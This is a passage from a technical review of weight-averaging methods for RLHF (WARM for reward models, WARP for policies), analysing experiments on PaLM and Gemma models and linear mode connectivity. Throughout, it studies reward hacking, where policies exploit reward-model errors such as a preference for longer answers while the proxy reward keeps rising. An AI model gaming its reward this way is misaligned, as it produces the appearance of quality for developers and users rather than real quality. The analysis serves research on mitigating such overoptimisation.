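| Labels the training pairs | PaLM-L |
| Reward models (the proxies) | PaLM-XXS |
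| Policy in reinforcement learning | PaLM-XS |
| Control reward | PaLM-XS, from a separate pre-training run |
| Judge for win rates | PaLM-L |

The labels follow the method from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which replaces human labellers with a language model. PaLM-L takes a post and two summaries, writes out its reasoning and outputs a preference. It does this once for each order of the summaries, because language models tend to favour a particular position.

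Ramé and colleagues built a second set of 92,000 pairs to measure accuracy under distribution shift. They generated its summaries at a high sampling temperature, using PaLM-XS models from before SFT, after SFT and after RLHF. These summaries are out of distribution relative to the GPT-3 summaries in the training data. However, they resemble the text that a reward model scores while a PaLM-XS policy trains, so the set is a sensible basis for ranking the ten reward models.

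The control model picks the preferred summary in 80.1% of these pairs. The averages built from the ten PaLM-XXS models all score between roughly 75% and 77%. With 92,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, so even a gain of half a point is measurable. Still, the differences in accuracy between merging schemes are small, and the case for WARM depends on what happens when a policy optimises against the merged model.

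### Training on flipped labels

People sometimes make mistakes when comparing answers, and a reward model with enough capacity can memorise those mistakes. Ramé and colleagues simulated such errors by flipping 25% of the training labels. They trained two reward models on the corrupted data with identical settings but in different data orders, then compared averaging the models' weights with averaging their predictions. The table gives the approximate range of accuracies for one such pair across all mixing ratios.

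| Subset | Accuracy | Averaged weights against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | 45–49% | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs of the same kind | 77–78% | Equal or higher |
| Pairs written by PaLM-XS models | 71–72% | Higher |

The first row measures agreement with labels that the team deliberately made wrong, so a lower score is better. The averaged network agrees with fewer of these labels than the ensemble does. It also fits the correct training labels slightly less well, but its advantage over the ensemble grows as the data differ more from the training set. The same ranking appeared in other pairs of models. Ramé and colleagues explain these results with a simple model in which averaging weights suppresses features that only some of the runs have learned.

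The effect is consistent but modest. A reward model that had memorised nothing, and was as accurate on the flipped pairs as on held-out ones, would agree with about 23% of the wrong labels. Both merged models agree with about twice as many. Averaging two networks therefore removes a few percentage points of an excess of more than 20. On the PaLM-XS summaries, flipping a quarter of the labels reduced the reward models' accuracy by about five points, and averaging two of them recovered less than one.

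The paper also states that ensembles fail to improve robustness to label noise. This fits its experiment on memorising the training labels, but as a general claim about ensembles in RLHF it conflicts with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which trained reward models of 44 million parameters on data with 25% label noise. With a small KL penalty, policies trained on ensembles stayed close to their best quality for 10,000 steps of PPO, and the benefit persisted at 35% noise. Both results can be true, because an ensemble whose members each memorise some wrong labels may still score new answers more reliably than any one member, and policy training depends on the scores of new answers.

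The flipped-label experiment tests WARM on the sort of noise for which it is best suited. Ramé and colleagues flipped the labels at random, so no feature of the text predicts which labels are wrong, and a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising individual cases. Human errors are often more regular. Ramé and colleagues note that tired labellers fall back on length, bullet points or politeness. Every run can learn a rule like "longer is better" from such data, and averaging the runs will then preserve it.

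### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy any further. Ramé and colleagues tried it with two SFT policies. For 15,000 posts, a PaLM model wrote 8 summaries each, and for 1,000 posts, a model of the older T5 family wrote 1,000 each. The KL from the SFT policy is approximately

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. These are small distances compared with those in reinforcement learning.

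WARM with two models selected summaries with a higher control reward than an ensemble of the same two models or either model alone. WARM with six models did even better. On clean labels, where control rewards ranged from roughly 3 to 7, the largest gain over the best single model was about 0.35 points. With flipped labels, it was about 0.6.

PaLM-L preferred the summaries selected by WARM to randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. Most of that preference comes from choosing among many candidates, and every reward model in the experiment comfortably beat random choice, so direct comparisons between methods are more informative. Summaries selected by WARM with six averaged models (M = 6) won about 50% to 62% of comparisons against those selected by other methods on clean labels, and about 50% to 70% on noisy data with flipped labels.

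Averaging also has the practical benefit of making the choice of reward model less important. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to which model will select well. On the T5 summaries, the second-ranked single model did better than the first-ranked one, although the first was more accurate on the test pairs.

However, best-of-N is a weak test of reward hacking. On clean labels, results were still improving at N = 1,000, so the policy had not yet reached the point where more optimisation makes the answers worse. Reaching that point requires reinforcement learning.

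### Reinforcement learning

The team trained PaLM-XS policies with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. They penalized KL from the SFT model with a coefficient β (written α in the paper) of 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for flipped ones.

The control reward rose and then collapsed, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Averaging more reward models gave a higher control reward at the same KL and delayed the collapse. Because the score comes from the control model, the gain isn't just a higher proxy score.

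The paper's two main results come from runs with clean labels, with PaLM-L used to compare the policies' outputs. The policy trained with WARM at M = 6 did best after 3,500 steps, when it beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons. That same policy won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further, but the best policy was no better. Ramé and colleagues suspect that their selection rule is the reason, since the models ranked seventh to tenth were less accurate than the first six. If so, a larger M adds stability but also admits weaker models. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may also explain part of the difference between six and ten.

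The team tested KL penalty strengths of β = 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. The best β was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, because the merged reward model stays reliable as the policy moves further from the SFT model. A developer who switches to WARM without lowering β may therefore miss part of the benefit.

This also makes the 79.4% win rate harder to interpret. Both policies in that comparison were trained with β = 0.003, which may put the single reward model at a disadvantage if it needs a stronger penalty than WARM. The fairest test would give each method its own best β and stopping point. When the team compared the two kinds of policy after equal numbers of steps, WARM's win rate ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on the step and β. WARM was ahead for much of training, though evidently not at every step.

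WARM delays the collapse but does not prevent it. At β = 0.001, the control reward in some runs fell from peaks near 10 to far below zero. The proxy reward keeps rising during the collapse, so someone who uses WARM still needs a control model or a judge to decide when to stop. The paper on ensembles with noisy labels claims that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. However, most of its curves end at a KL of 150, while WARM's main curves extend to about 1,000, so the two papers cover different amounts of optimisation.

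### The ensemble baseline

The comparison with ensembles is fair at M = 2, where the ensemble and WARM combine the same two reward models. WARM outperformed the ensemble in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, even though weight averaging began as a way to approximate averaged predictions with less compute.

The strongest WARM results use six or ten models, but for computational reasons the ensemble never had more than two. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used five members in all their ensembles. The WARM experiments don't compare an ensemble of six with WARM at M = 6, so the advantage there could come from the method or from the larger number of models. Best-of-N would have allowed this comparison with little extra compute, because the summaries are fixed, each reward model needs to score them only once, and any ensemble's score is the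 mean of the stored scores.

A developer with a fixed budget might still prefer six averaged models to an ensemble of two, because the merged model takes less compute to run. But that doesn't establish that averaging weights gives a better reward than averaging predictions when both methods use the same models.

### PaLM-L as labeller and judge

PaLM-L generated the preference labels used to train the reward models and later judged which policy won. Because the policies were trained to maximize the scores from those reward models, a policy can win either by writing better summaries or by matching preferences specific to PaLM-L, and the win rate does not distinguish the two.

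Judging a policy by the source of the reward model's labels is the right design if reward hacking means exploiting differences between the reward model and that source. Gao and colleagues likewise used their gold model both to label the data and to measure the result. Ramé and colleagues also did this in a best-of-N experiment, with the PaLM-XS control model as labeller, and WARM again beat the single models and the ensemble of two. The results support the claim that a policy trained with WARM follows the labeller's preferences more closely, but they do not show whether people would prefer its summaries.

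Lee and colleagues' labelling method agreed with human raters on 78.0% of summary pairs, in a sample that left out pairs on which the raters had not been confident. If the judge's disagreements with people were random, a policy whose summaries people always preferred would still win only 78% of the judge's comparisons, and a rate of 99.8% would be impossible. Either the improvement over the SFT model was so obvious that the judge almost never erred, or the policy had learned to produce summaries that this judge in particular rates highly, or both.

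Lee and colleagues also trained a similar policy, a PaLM 2 XS model, on AI-labelled summaries with a version of REINFORCE, and human raters preferred it to the SFT model 71% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 99.8% win rate, because the reward models differed and disagreement among people pulls any human win rate towards 50%. Still, the gap is too large to treat 99.8% as an estimate of human preference.

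Length is one likely source of such a gap. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and they confirmed that the improvement remained after they corrected for length. Ramé and colleagues report no such correction. They acknowledge that human judgments would have been ideal and that they used PaLM-L because it was cheaper.

The control reward is a partial safeguard. It comes from a larger network with its own pre-training, so it should not share errors that the PaLM-XXS models inherited from their pre-training. But the paper mentions only PaLM-L's labels for training it, and if it was trained only on those, it would share PaLM-L's mistakes.

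### Errors that every run shares

The most important limitation that Ramé and colleagues discuss is that averaging cannot remove a bias that all the reward models share. If each model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the merged one probably will too. They suggest that removing such a bias may require other techniques, such as retraining the last layer or adding a penalty that favours features which remain predictive across different conditions.

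Ensemble experiments show how often reward models share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data. On TL;DR, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pre-training runs chose different summaries more than half the time.

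Reward models overrated answers selected by other models with the same pre-training. They scored these answers higher than models with different pre-training did, and this gap did not close as the models grew. Ensembles whose members had different pre-training therefore generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though both improved on single models.

WARM can combine only reward models that share their pre-training, which is a serious constraint. Baklava loosens the requirement to start from the same SFT checkpoint but still needs the same pre-trained model. Ramé and colleagues list the need for shared pre-training as a disadvantage compared with prediction ensembles, which can also mix architectures. WARM is therefore limited to the less diverse of the two kinds of ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, although it may use that diversity more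 efficiently.

Some errors remained even when the reward models in an ensemble had different pre-training. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble made the same mistake. Because they are trained on the same preference data, no way of combining them is likely to correct such a mistake without new data or a different training method.

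Another limitation of WARM is that it returns a single score, which doesn't show how much the reward models disagree. An ensemble produces M scores, and a wide spread suggests that the reward models may not score the answer reliably. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, for example, discourages the policy from producing such answers. Ramé and colleagues reply that, according to Eisenstein and colleagues, a plain mean often performs about as well as these more cautious rules. The spread may therefore matter little for training, but a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers for human review would not have it.

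The evidence for WARM in reinforcement learning also comes from small models on one summarising task. In the conference version of the paper, Ramé and colleagues also tested merged reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their accuracy held up well, but no policy was trained with them. A summary is short and stays close to its source, so a policy has fewer ways to get a high reward than it would in open conversation. WARM might help more in conversation because there are more errors to exploit, or it might help less because more of those errors are shared by all the runs.

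The last limitation that Ramé and colleagues name is that WARM improves only the reward model and leaves the other problems of RLHF as they were. One of these is the alignment tax, and none of the WARM experiments measures how well the trained policies keep their older abilities. The lower β that suits WARM also allows the policies to move further from the SFT model, so a developer could gain reward but lose more of those abilities.

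## Experiments with merged policies

In June 2024, five months after WARM, Ramé and colleagues released WARP, which averages policies instead of reward models and uses a single reward model throughout. It is designed to raise the reward a policy can reach at any given KL.

### The algorithm

WARP needs an SFT model, a reward model and a set of prompts. One iteration has four steps:

1. Start M reinforcement-learning runs from the same weights θ_init, which in the first iteration are θ_sft. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts.
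2. In each run, penalise KL from a moving average of that run's own policy (the EMA anchor) instead of KL from the SFT model.
3. Merge the M trained policies by spherical linear interpolation of their task vectors (SLERP).
4. Mix the merged policy with θ_init, keeping a share η of the merged task vector. This is linear interpolation towards the initialization (LITI), and the result becomes θ_init for the next iteration.

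After the last iteration, the developer mixes the final merged policy with θ_sft at several values of η and chooses one of the resulting models.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, an open 28-layer language model from Google, using conversation prompts and a variant of REINFORCE. By default, each run has 9,000 steps with a batch size of 128, or about 1.15 million sampled answers. The default settings are β = 0.1 for the KL penalty, two runs per iteration (M = 2) and η = 0.3.

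### The moving anchor

Ordinary RLHF charges the policy for KL from the SFT model, which never changes. WARP uses an exponential moving average of the policy's weights θ as the reference. It starts at θ_init, and after every training step the algorithm moves it slightly towards the current policy:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ

For an answer y, the policy then receives the reward

r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ema(y|x) )

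With μ = 0.01, the starting weights make up 0.99^t of the average after t steps. That share falls to one half after 69 steps and to 1% after about 460, early in a run of 9,000. From then on, the anchor is roughly the policy of 100 steps earlier, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the SFT model.

A formula from a later method with a moving anchor makes this precise. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derived how the gap between policy and anchor develops if the reward gradient g stays constant. The gap settles at

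gap = s · g / (μ + s · β · c)

where s is the learning rate and c measures how quickly KL grows in the direction of movement. The anchor closes a share μ of the gap at each step, so the policy's steady speed is μ times the gap. With a fixed anchor, μ is zero and so is the speed, which means the policy comes to rest at a distance of g / (β · c). With any positive μ, it keeps moving for as long as the reward pulls it.

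When the penalty is strong, the speed is close to μ · g / (β · c), so halving μ slows the policy as much as doubling β. This fits the results of Ramé and colleagues, who tried μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2 and found that lowering μ and raising β had similar effects. Both slowed training and marginally improved the front.

The WARP paper gives μ as 0.01 in its description of the method and the set-up, but as 0.1 in its account of the main anchor comparison. A value of 0.1 would shorten the EMA's half-life to under seven steps. The correct value is almost certainly 0.01, because according to the caption for the experiment with μ = 0.005, all earlier runs with an EMA anchor used 0.01.

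In that main comparison, the other runs used the SFT model as a fixed anchor. With β = 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, the policy matched the EMA run at low KL but levelled off at about −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the team stopped the run. The policy with the EMA anchor reached higher rewards and had the best Pareto front of reward against KL.

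Ramé and colleagues give two explanations: the penalty relaxes by itself as the anchor moves away from the SFT model, and the averaged weights are a better model to imitate than the latest weights. Runs with a fixed anchor give some support to the second explanation, since a moving average of the policy's weights did as well as the policy itself or better.

A remark by Gao and colleagues also supports moving anchors. PPO's built-in penalty on KL from a *recent* copy of the policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on KL from the initial policy, though they did not know why. Their observation is informative because they had a gold reward to check against.

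Once the anchor has moved away from the SFT model, nothing in the reinforcement-learning run keeps the policy near that model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes a method that keeps the policy near it by interpolating the reference between the current and the initial policy. WARP moves the policy back towards the SFT model only after training, through LITI.

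### Merging along an arc

Suppose two runs have produced the task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, and Ω is the angle between them. SLERP combines them as

θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · τ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · τ₂

where λ = ½ gives both policies the same share. WARP applies the formula to each layer separately, with a separate angle for each.

In the Gemma experiments, the task vectors of different runs had nearly equal lengths and were almost orthogonal, with Ω close to 90°. For two such vectors, both SLERP coefficients are sin 45° = 0.71, and by Pythagoras the merged vector is as long as each original. The plain mean uses coefficients of 0.5, so its vector is 0.71 times as long. Both merged vectors point in the same direction, so the plain mean gives the same model as SLERP followed by LITI at η = 0.71.

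The mean of two vectors of equal length is cos(Ω/2) times as long as each of them, where Ω is the angle between them, so a larger angle means a greater loss of length. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work that found angles of 40° to 80° between models from *supervised* fine-tuning, at which averaging would shorten the vectors by 6% to 23%. They suspect that the angles are larger in RLHF because each policy learns from its own answers, whereas supervised models all imitate the same ones.

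Applying SLERP to the task vectors rather than to the full weights is essential. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the full weights of two fine-tuned policies are nearly parallel, and interpolating them along an arc gave almost the same results as the plain mean.

For more than two policies, WARP merges them one after another, with λ = 1/m for the m-th policy. Ramé and colleagues call this rule "certainly suboptimal", and working out the coefficients for orthogonal task vectors of length 1 shows why.

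| Policies merged | Length of the plain mean | SLERP coefficient of the first two policies | SLERP coefficient of the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With five policies, each of the first two gets about 1.7 times the weight of the last, although the rule is meant to weight all five equally, so the result depends on the order of merging. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which merges three models from separate reinforcement-learning runs, also notes that sequential and joint SLERP are not equivalent. In the WARP experiments, the standard deviation across five repetitions was small, so the order may matter little when all the policies come from the same recipe.

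Merging two policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy had alone, at a slightly higher KL divergence. The reward was highest when the two policies were weighted equally and with the longest training, 9,000 steps. Taking the plain mean of their weights raised the reward less but lowered the KL divergence.

The coefficients suggest how a merged policy can outperform both of the policies it combines. If the effects of weight changes add up, a change common to both runs enters the merged vector at 1.41 times its original size, and a change found in only one run enters at 0.71 times. Scaling the merged vector by 0.71 then returns the common changes to full size and leaves the others at half. If the common changes produce most of the reward and the others mostly add KL, the merged policy gets the same reward at a lower KL.

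Ramé and colleagues conclude that SLERP reaches high-reward regions that the plain mean does not. They also extended the plain mean's task vector, with η up to 2, and found that it performed like SLERP at low KL but somewhat worse at high reward. If the merge combined two task vectors that were orthogonal and equal in length in every layer, the two curves would coincide. The gap must therefore come from layers that don't meet these conditions, from unequal shares if the test merged more than two policies, or from noise. SLERP's clearest advantage is practical, because a given η always moves the model about the same distance, whereas with the plain mean of five policies, η = 0.3 would move it by only 0.13 times the length of one policy's task vector.

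### Interpolation towards the starting point

LITI is the same operation as mixing a finished model with its start, applied here to a merged policy:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_slerp

The team evaluated six values of η between 0 and 1. KL was almost linear in η, while the reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Halving the merged task vector therefore roughly halves the KL but gives up less than half the gain in reward. The resulting fronts lay above the training trajectories of both parent policies, so interpolating back from the end of training gave a higher reward at the same KL than stopping early. Longer training helped even at low KL, as long as η was smaller. Merging more policies, up to M = 5, improved the front further.

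The paper's closest control for separating the effect of merging from that of interpolation applies LITI to a single policy. Reward rose much less than with two merged policies. Averaging four checkpoints from one run, taken after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps, did not help. These results are fairly good evidence that independent runs contribute something that one run of the same length lacks.

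But two runs of 9,000 steps also use twice as much training as one. The paper has no single run with the same total amount of training, either 18,000 steps long or with batches of 256 answers. Larger batches would be an especially useful control because they also average out some of the randomness that makes the runs differ.

Ramé and colleagues had no suitable formula for choosing η. An existing rule for merging supervised models sets it to 2 cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω), which gives 0.67 at 60° but zero at 90°, and would have erased the whole update. They therefore compared two values for the start of the second iteration. Starting from η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, and η = 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65. Merging all four runs from the two starting points did better still, but took twice the compute.

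### Five iterations and their cost

With η = 0.3, each iteration moves the starting point for the next by 30% of its merged task vector. Ramé and colleagues compare this to distributed training, in which several machines train separately and a central optimiser applies their combined update. In this comparison, η is the central optimiser's learning rate. They ran five iterations of two runs each and shortened the later runs to save compute. The Pareto front of reward against KL improved with every iteration, though the gains shrank.

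They then compared the policies with models from the company Mistral on held-out prompts. For each prompt, a policy scores 0.5 if its response is rated "slightly better", 1 if "better" and 1.5 if "much better". The scores are negative when the Mistral model wins and zero for a tie. The table lists the average scores and the number of reinforcement-learning steps needed to reach each policy.

| Policy | Total RL steps | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
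|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, first release (1.0) | not given | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B, updated release (1.1) | not given | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with EMA anchor | 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 18,000 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 32,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 46,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 56,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
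| WARP, iteration 5 | 66,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

If every preference were slight, a score of 0.26 would mean that WARP's win rate was 52 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The step from the single EMA run to iteration 1 is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because both use the same reward model, algorithm and anchor, and iteration 1 adds only a second run and the merging. That step accounts for over half of the total gain against each opponent, including 0.07 of the 0.10 against Mistral 7B v2.

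Ramé and colleagues report neither the number of prompts nor any uncertainties. If there were 1,000 prompts and the standard deviation per prompt were 0.8, each score would have a standard error of about 0.025, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 0.036. The first iteration's gain of 0.07 would then be about two standard errors. The later changes total at most 0.05 and would be hard to distinguish from noise, although using the same prompts for every policy reduces the error. Agreement across the three opponents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy's answers are probably the same in all three comparisons.

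Three iterations take 46,000 steps, about five times as many as the baseline run, and nearly 5.9 million sampled answers. The two runs in each iteration can proceed in parallel, so with enough hardware the training takes only as long as 23,000 steps. The extra compute is needed only for training, and the final model takes no more compute to run than any other Gemma 7B. Ramé and colleagues regard the extra training as an advantage because it lets developers use more compute to get a better-aligned model.

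That argument needs a comparison with other uses of the same compute. A single policy could train for 46,000 steps with LITI at the end, or several policies could train from the SFT model for the same total number of steps and be merged once. Longer training and a larger M both improved the front in the team's experiments, so either alternative might account for some of the gain attributed to iteration in the table. Without these baselines, the results support WARP as a way to use more compute, but they don't show that it is the best way.

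### Benchmarks and the alignment tax

The main experiments measure forgetting by KL from the SFT model. This is a weak substitute for testing old abilities, since InstructGPT's regressions in reading comprehension persisted even under a much stronger KL penalty. Benchmark scores for the third iteration, measured without solved examples in the prompt, are more direct evidence.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 (%) | WARP, iteration 3 (%) | Difference |
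|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 | +11.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 | +5.4 |
| MBPP, Python programming | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |
| HumanEval, Python programming | 46.9 | 50.0 | +3.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 56.4 | 57.6 | +1.2 |
| Big-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 | +5.7 |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so WARP solved about 148 more of them, a gain of about six standard errors. The HumanEval difference is less certain because it is only five problems out of 164.

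The table compares the merged model with Gemma 1.1, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of merging. Gemma 1.1 is a released model that was trained with a "novel RLHF method", according to Google's *Gemma Model Card* for the 2B version, so the two models may also differ in their SFT data, reward model and prompts. The single EMA run would have been the right baseline, but the table leaves it out. Gemma 1.1 and the single EMA run score about the same in the preference tests, but this does not imply that they would score the same in mathematics.

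The table also omits scores for the SFT model that WARP started from, so readers cannot tell whether WARP lost fewer abilities than ordinary RLHF, gained new ones, or had a better starting point. The WARP experiments therefore do not measure the alignment tax. A policy trained with WARP can score well on older tests, which is consistent with a small tax but does not establish one.

None of the six benchmarks tests safety, which could suffer because LITI undoes part of RLHF. The Gemma merges by Hu and colleagues became less safe even with a small share of pre-trained weights. WARP mixes in the SFT model instead, so it may well lose less safety. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training of this kind would need a safety assessment at every iteration.

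They examined diversity by sampling pairs of answers to the same prompt and measuring how similar the two were in meaning with BLEURT, an automatic metric. Similarity rose with KL, both during ordinary training and along the LITI curves. Interpolating back towards the SFT model therefore restores variety as well as lowering KL. This also implies that a merged policy with a higher KL, such as one straight from SLERP, will tend to give more similar answers to the same prompt.

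### No control reward

Every reward-KL front in the WARP paper measures the same reward that the policies were trained to maximise. Ramé and colleagues explain that their reward model was already the largest available, so they had no stronger one to use as a control. They also say that the reward model approximates human preferences well only near the SFT model, and that policies can hack it when they move further away.

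A better trade-off between proxy reward and KL does not necessarily mean less reward hacking, as Gao and colleagues showed in their runs with a KL penalty. They also note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, targeted changes can alter its behaviour a great deal with little increase in KL. If averaging removes changes of the first kind, the merged policy will have a higher proxy reward at the same KL, whether that reward comes from better answers or from the reward model's errors.

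Merging may even make some errors grow. Every run in WARP trains against the same reward model, so several runs can learn to exploit the same error. Merging can weaken an exploit that only one run found, but SLERP enlarges whatever the task vectors have in common, whether that is a real improvement or an exploit that all the runs found.

The front measured by proxy reward still improved in iterations 4 and 5, but scores in the preference tests stopped rising after iteration 3, and the score against Mistral 7B v2 fell from 0.26 to 0.24. Reward hacking usually begins this way, but the decline is small enough to be noise, and the last two iterations also used shorter runs.

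Repetition by itself offers little protection. Gao and colleagues calculated what happens when developers split training into k rounds and use fresh human feedback to train a new reward model for each round. If their fitted constants a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold reward becomes

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Three rounds would then add about 1.1 · b · d. The gain depends on the new reward models, which can correct errors in the region the policy has just reached. WARP repeats the reinforcement learning with the original reward model, so the same benefit does not follow from this calculation.

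The preference tests are a partial check, because their scores do not come from the training reward. They favour WARP over the single EMA run, which is evidence that at least some of the extra reward in the early iterations reflects better answers. Ramé and colleagues do not name the judge, but it was probably a language model, since they cite a paper on using language models as judges. The judge could share some of the reward model's preferences.

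The team could have trained the policies against a smaller reward model and kept the large one as a control, as in the WARM experiments. The policies would probably have been worse, but the experiment could have shown whether WARP delays the point at which more optimisation makes answers worse.

### Longer answers

Answer length is the most direct sign of reward hacking in WARP. Ramé and colleagues found that their policies wrote longer answers as KL increased. At the same KL, answers were also longer after the third iteration of merging than after the first. Some of the improvement in the front between those iterations may therefore come from longer answers earning higher rewards. Length may also have affected the preference tests, since the paper reports no correction for it there.

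As a remedy, the team subtracted 0.0005 times the answer's length from the reward. If length is measured in tokens, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.05. The rewards of the two runs with fixed anchors at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 levelled off 0.16 apart, which would equal the penalty for 320 extra tokens. A single policy trained with this penalty wrote much shorter answers as training went on.

Merging that policy with one trained without the penalty also reduced the length bias and improved the reward-KL front. Ramé and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater diversity of the two policies. The idea of merging policies trained on different rewards comes from earlier work on rewarded soups. The improvement here suggests that varying only the order of the prompts, as the main experiments do, may not make the best use of several runs.

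A length penalty targets an error that the developer already knows about, and it may not fully correct even that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The correction changed the frontier of win rate against KL but did not relieve overoptimization, and may have made it worse. The reported WARP preference tests include no policy trained with the penalty. Comparing the first and third iterations on answers of similar length would have shown how much of the later gain was due to quality.

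## Measurements of linear mode connectivity

WARM and WARP both rely on linear mode connectivity (LMC) to produce working networks with weights that no training run reached. WARP works even when it merges policies whose task vectors are almost at right angles. Researchers first measured LMC in image classifiers and later in reward models and policies.

### Two versions of the definition

To test for LMC, one evaluates networks on the straight line between two trained ones, θ_λ = (1 − λ) · θ_A + λ · θ_B. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the barrier on this line as the highest error E along it minus the mean error of the two ends:

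barrier = max_λ E(θ_λ) − ½ · (E(θ_A) + E(θ_B))

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 points on the line between each pair and, to allow for noise, counted the pair as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

The formula works well when both ends are equally good. But suppose one network has an error of 10%, the other 20%, and the error climbs steadily from one to the other. The formula then gives a barrier of five points, although there is no bump on the line. This matters for RLHF, where the SFT model and the trained policy usually have quite different scores. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore uses the largest deviation from the interpolated loss, which for errors means

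barrier = max_λ [ E(θ_λ) − (1 − λ) · E(θ_A) − λ · E(θ_B) ]

In the example, this barrier is zero.

The condition behind WARM is stricter because it leaves no room for a small drop. Ramé and colleagues require that for every λ between 0 and 1

Acc(θ_λ) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(θ_A) + λ · Acc(θ_B)

where Acc is the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A merged model one point less accurate than both its parents would count as connected under the two-point rule, but it would fail this test.

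A mix can pass even the strict version of the test and still score below its better parent. *OckBench* (2025), a reasoning-efficiency benchmark, includes a mix of two versions of Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba. The version trained to reason at length scored 22.0%, the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 13.5%, and a mix with a 60% share of the reasoning version scored 20.0%. The interpolated score is 18.6%, so the mix passes the strict test despite scoring below the reasoning version.

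### Why a straight line might be expected to fail

One obstacle is that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The other is permutation symmetry: the hidden units in a layer can change places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁ · x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂ · x)

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), the first unit handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and the network returns the absolute value of x. Swapping the units gives w = (−1, 1) and the same function. But averaging the weights of the two networks gives w = (0, 0), and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

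The units in a 1,000-unit hidden layer can be ordered in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, and nothing leads two runs with different random starting weights to the same ordering. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers commonly find LMC when two networks share the early part of their training or when the units of one have been reordered to match the other's. The averaging methods for RLHF depend on shared training.

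### Shared training and shared pre-training

Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share to be linearly connected. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them. For every network except the smallest, the error midway between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing only the starting weights was not enough.

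They then trained one network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies separately to the end. The barrier disappeared once the shared part was long enough:

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies split later in training have less time to drift apart, which could by itself have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues also trained every copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full training length after the split. The barriers were the same as before, which suggests that the cause is the state of the network at the split.

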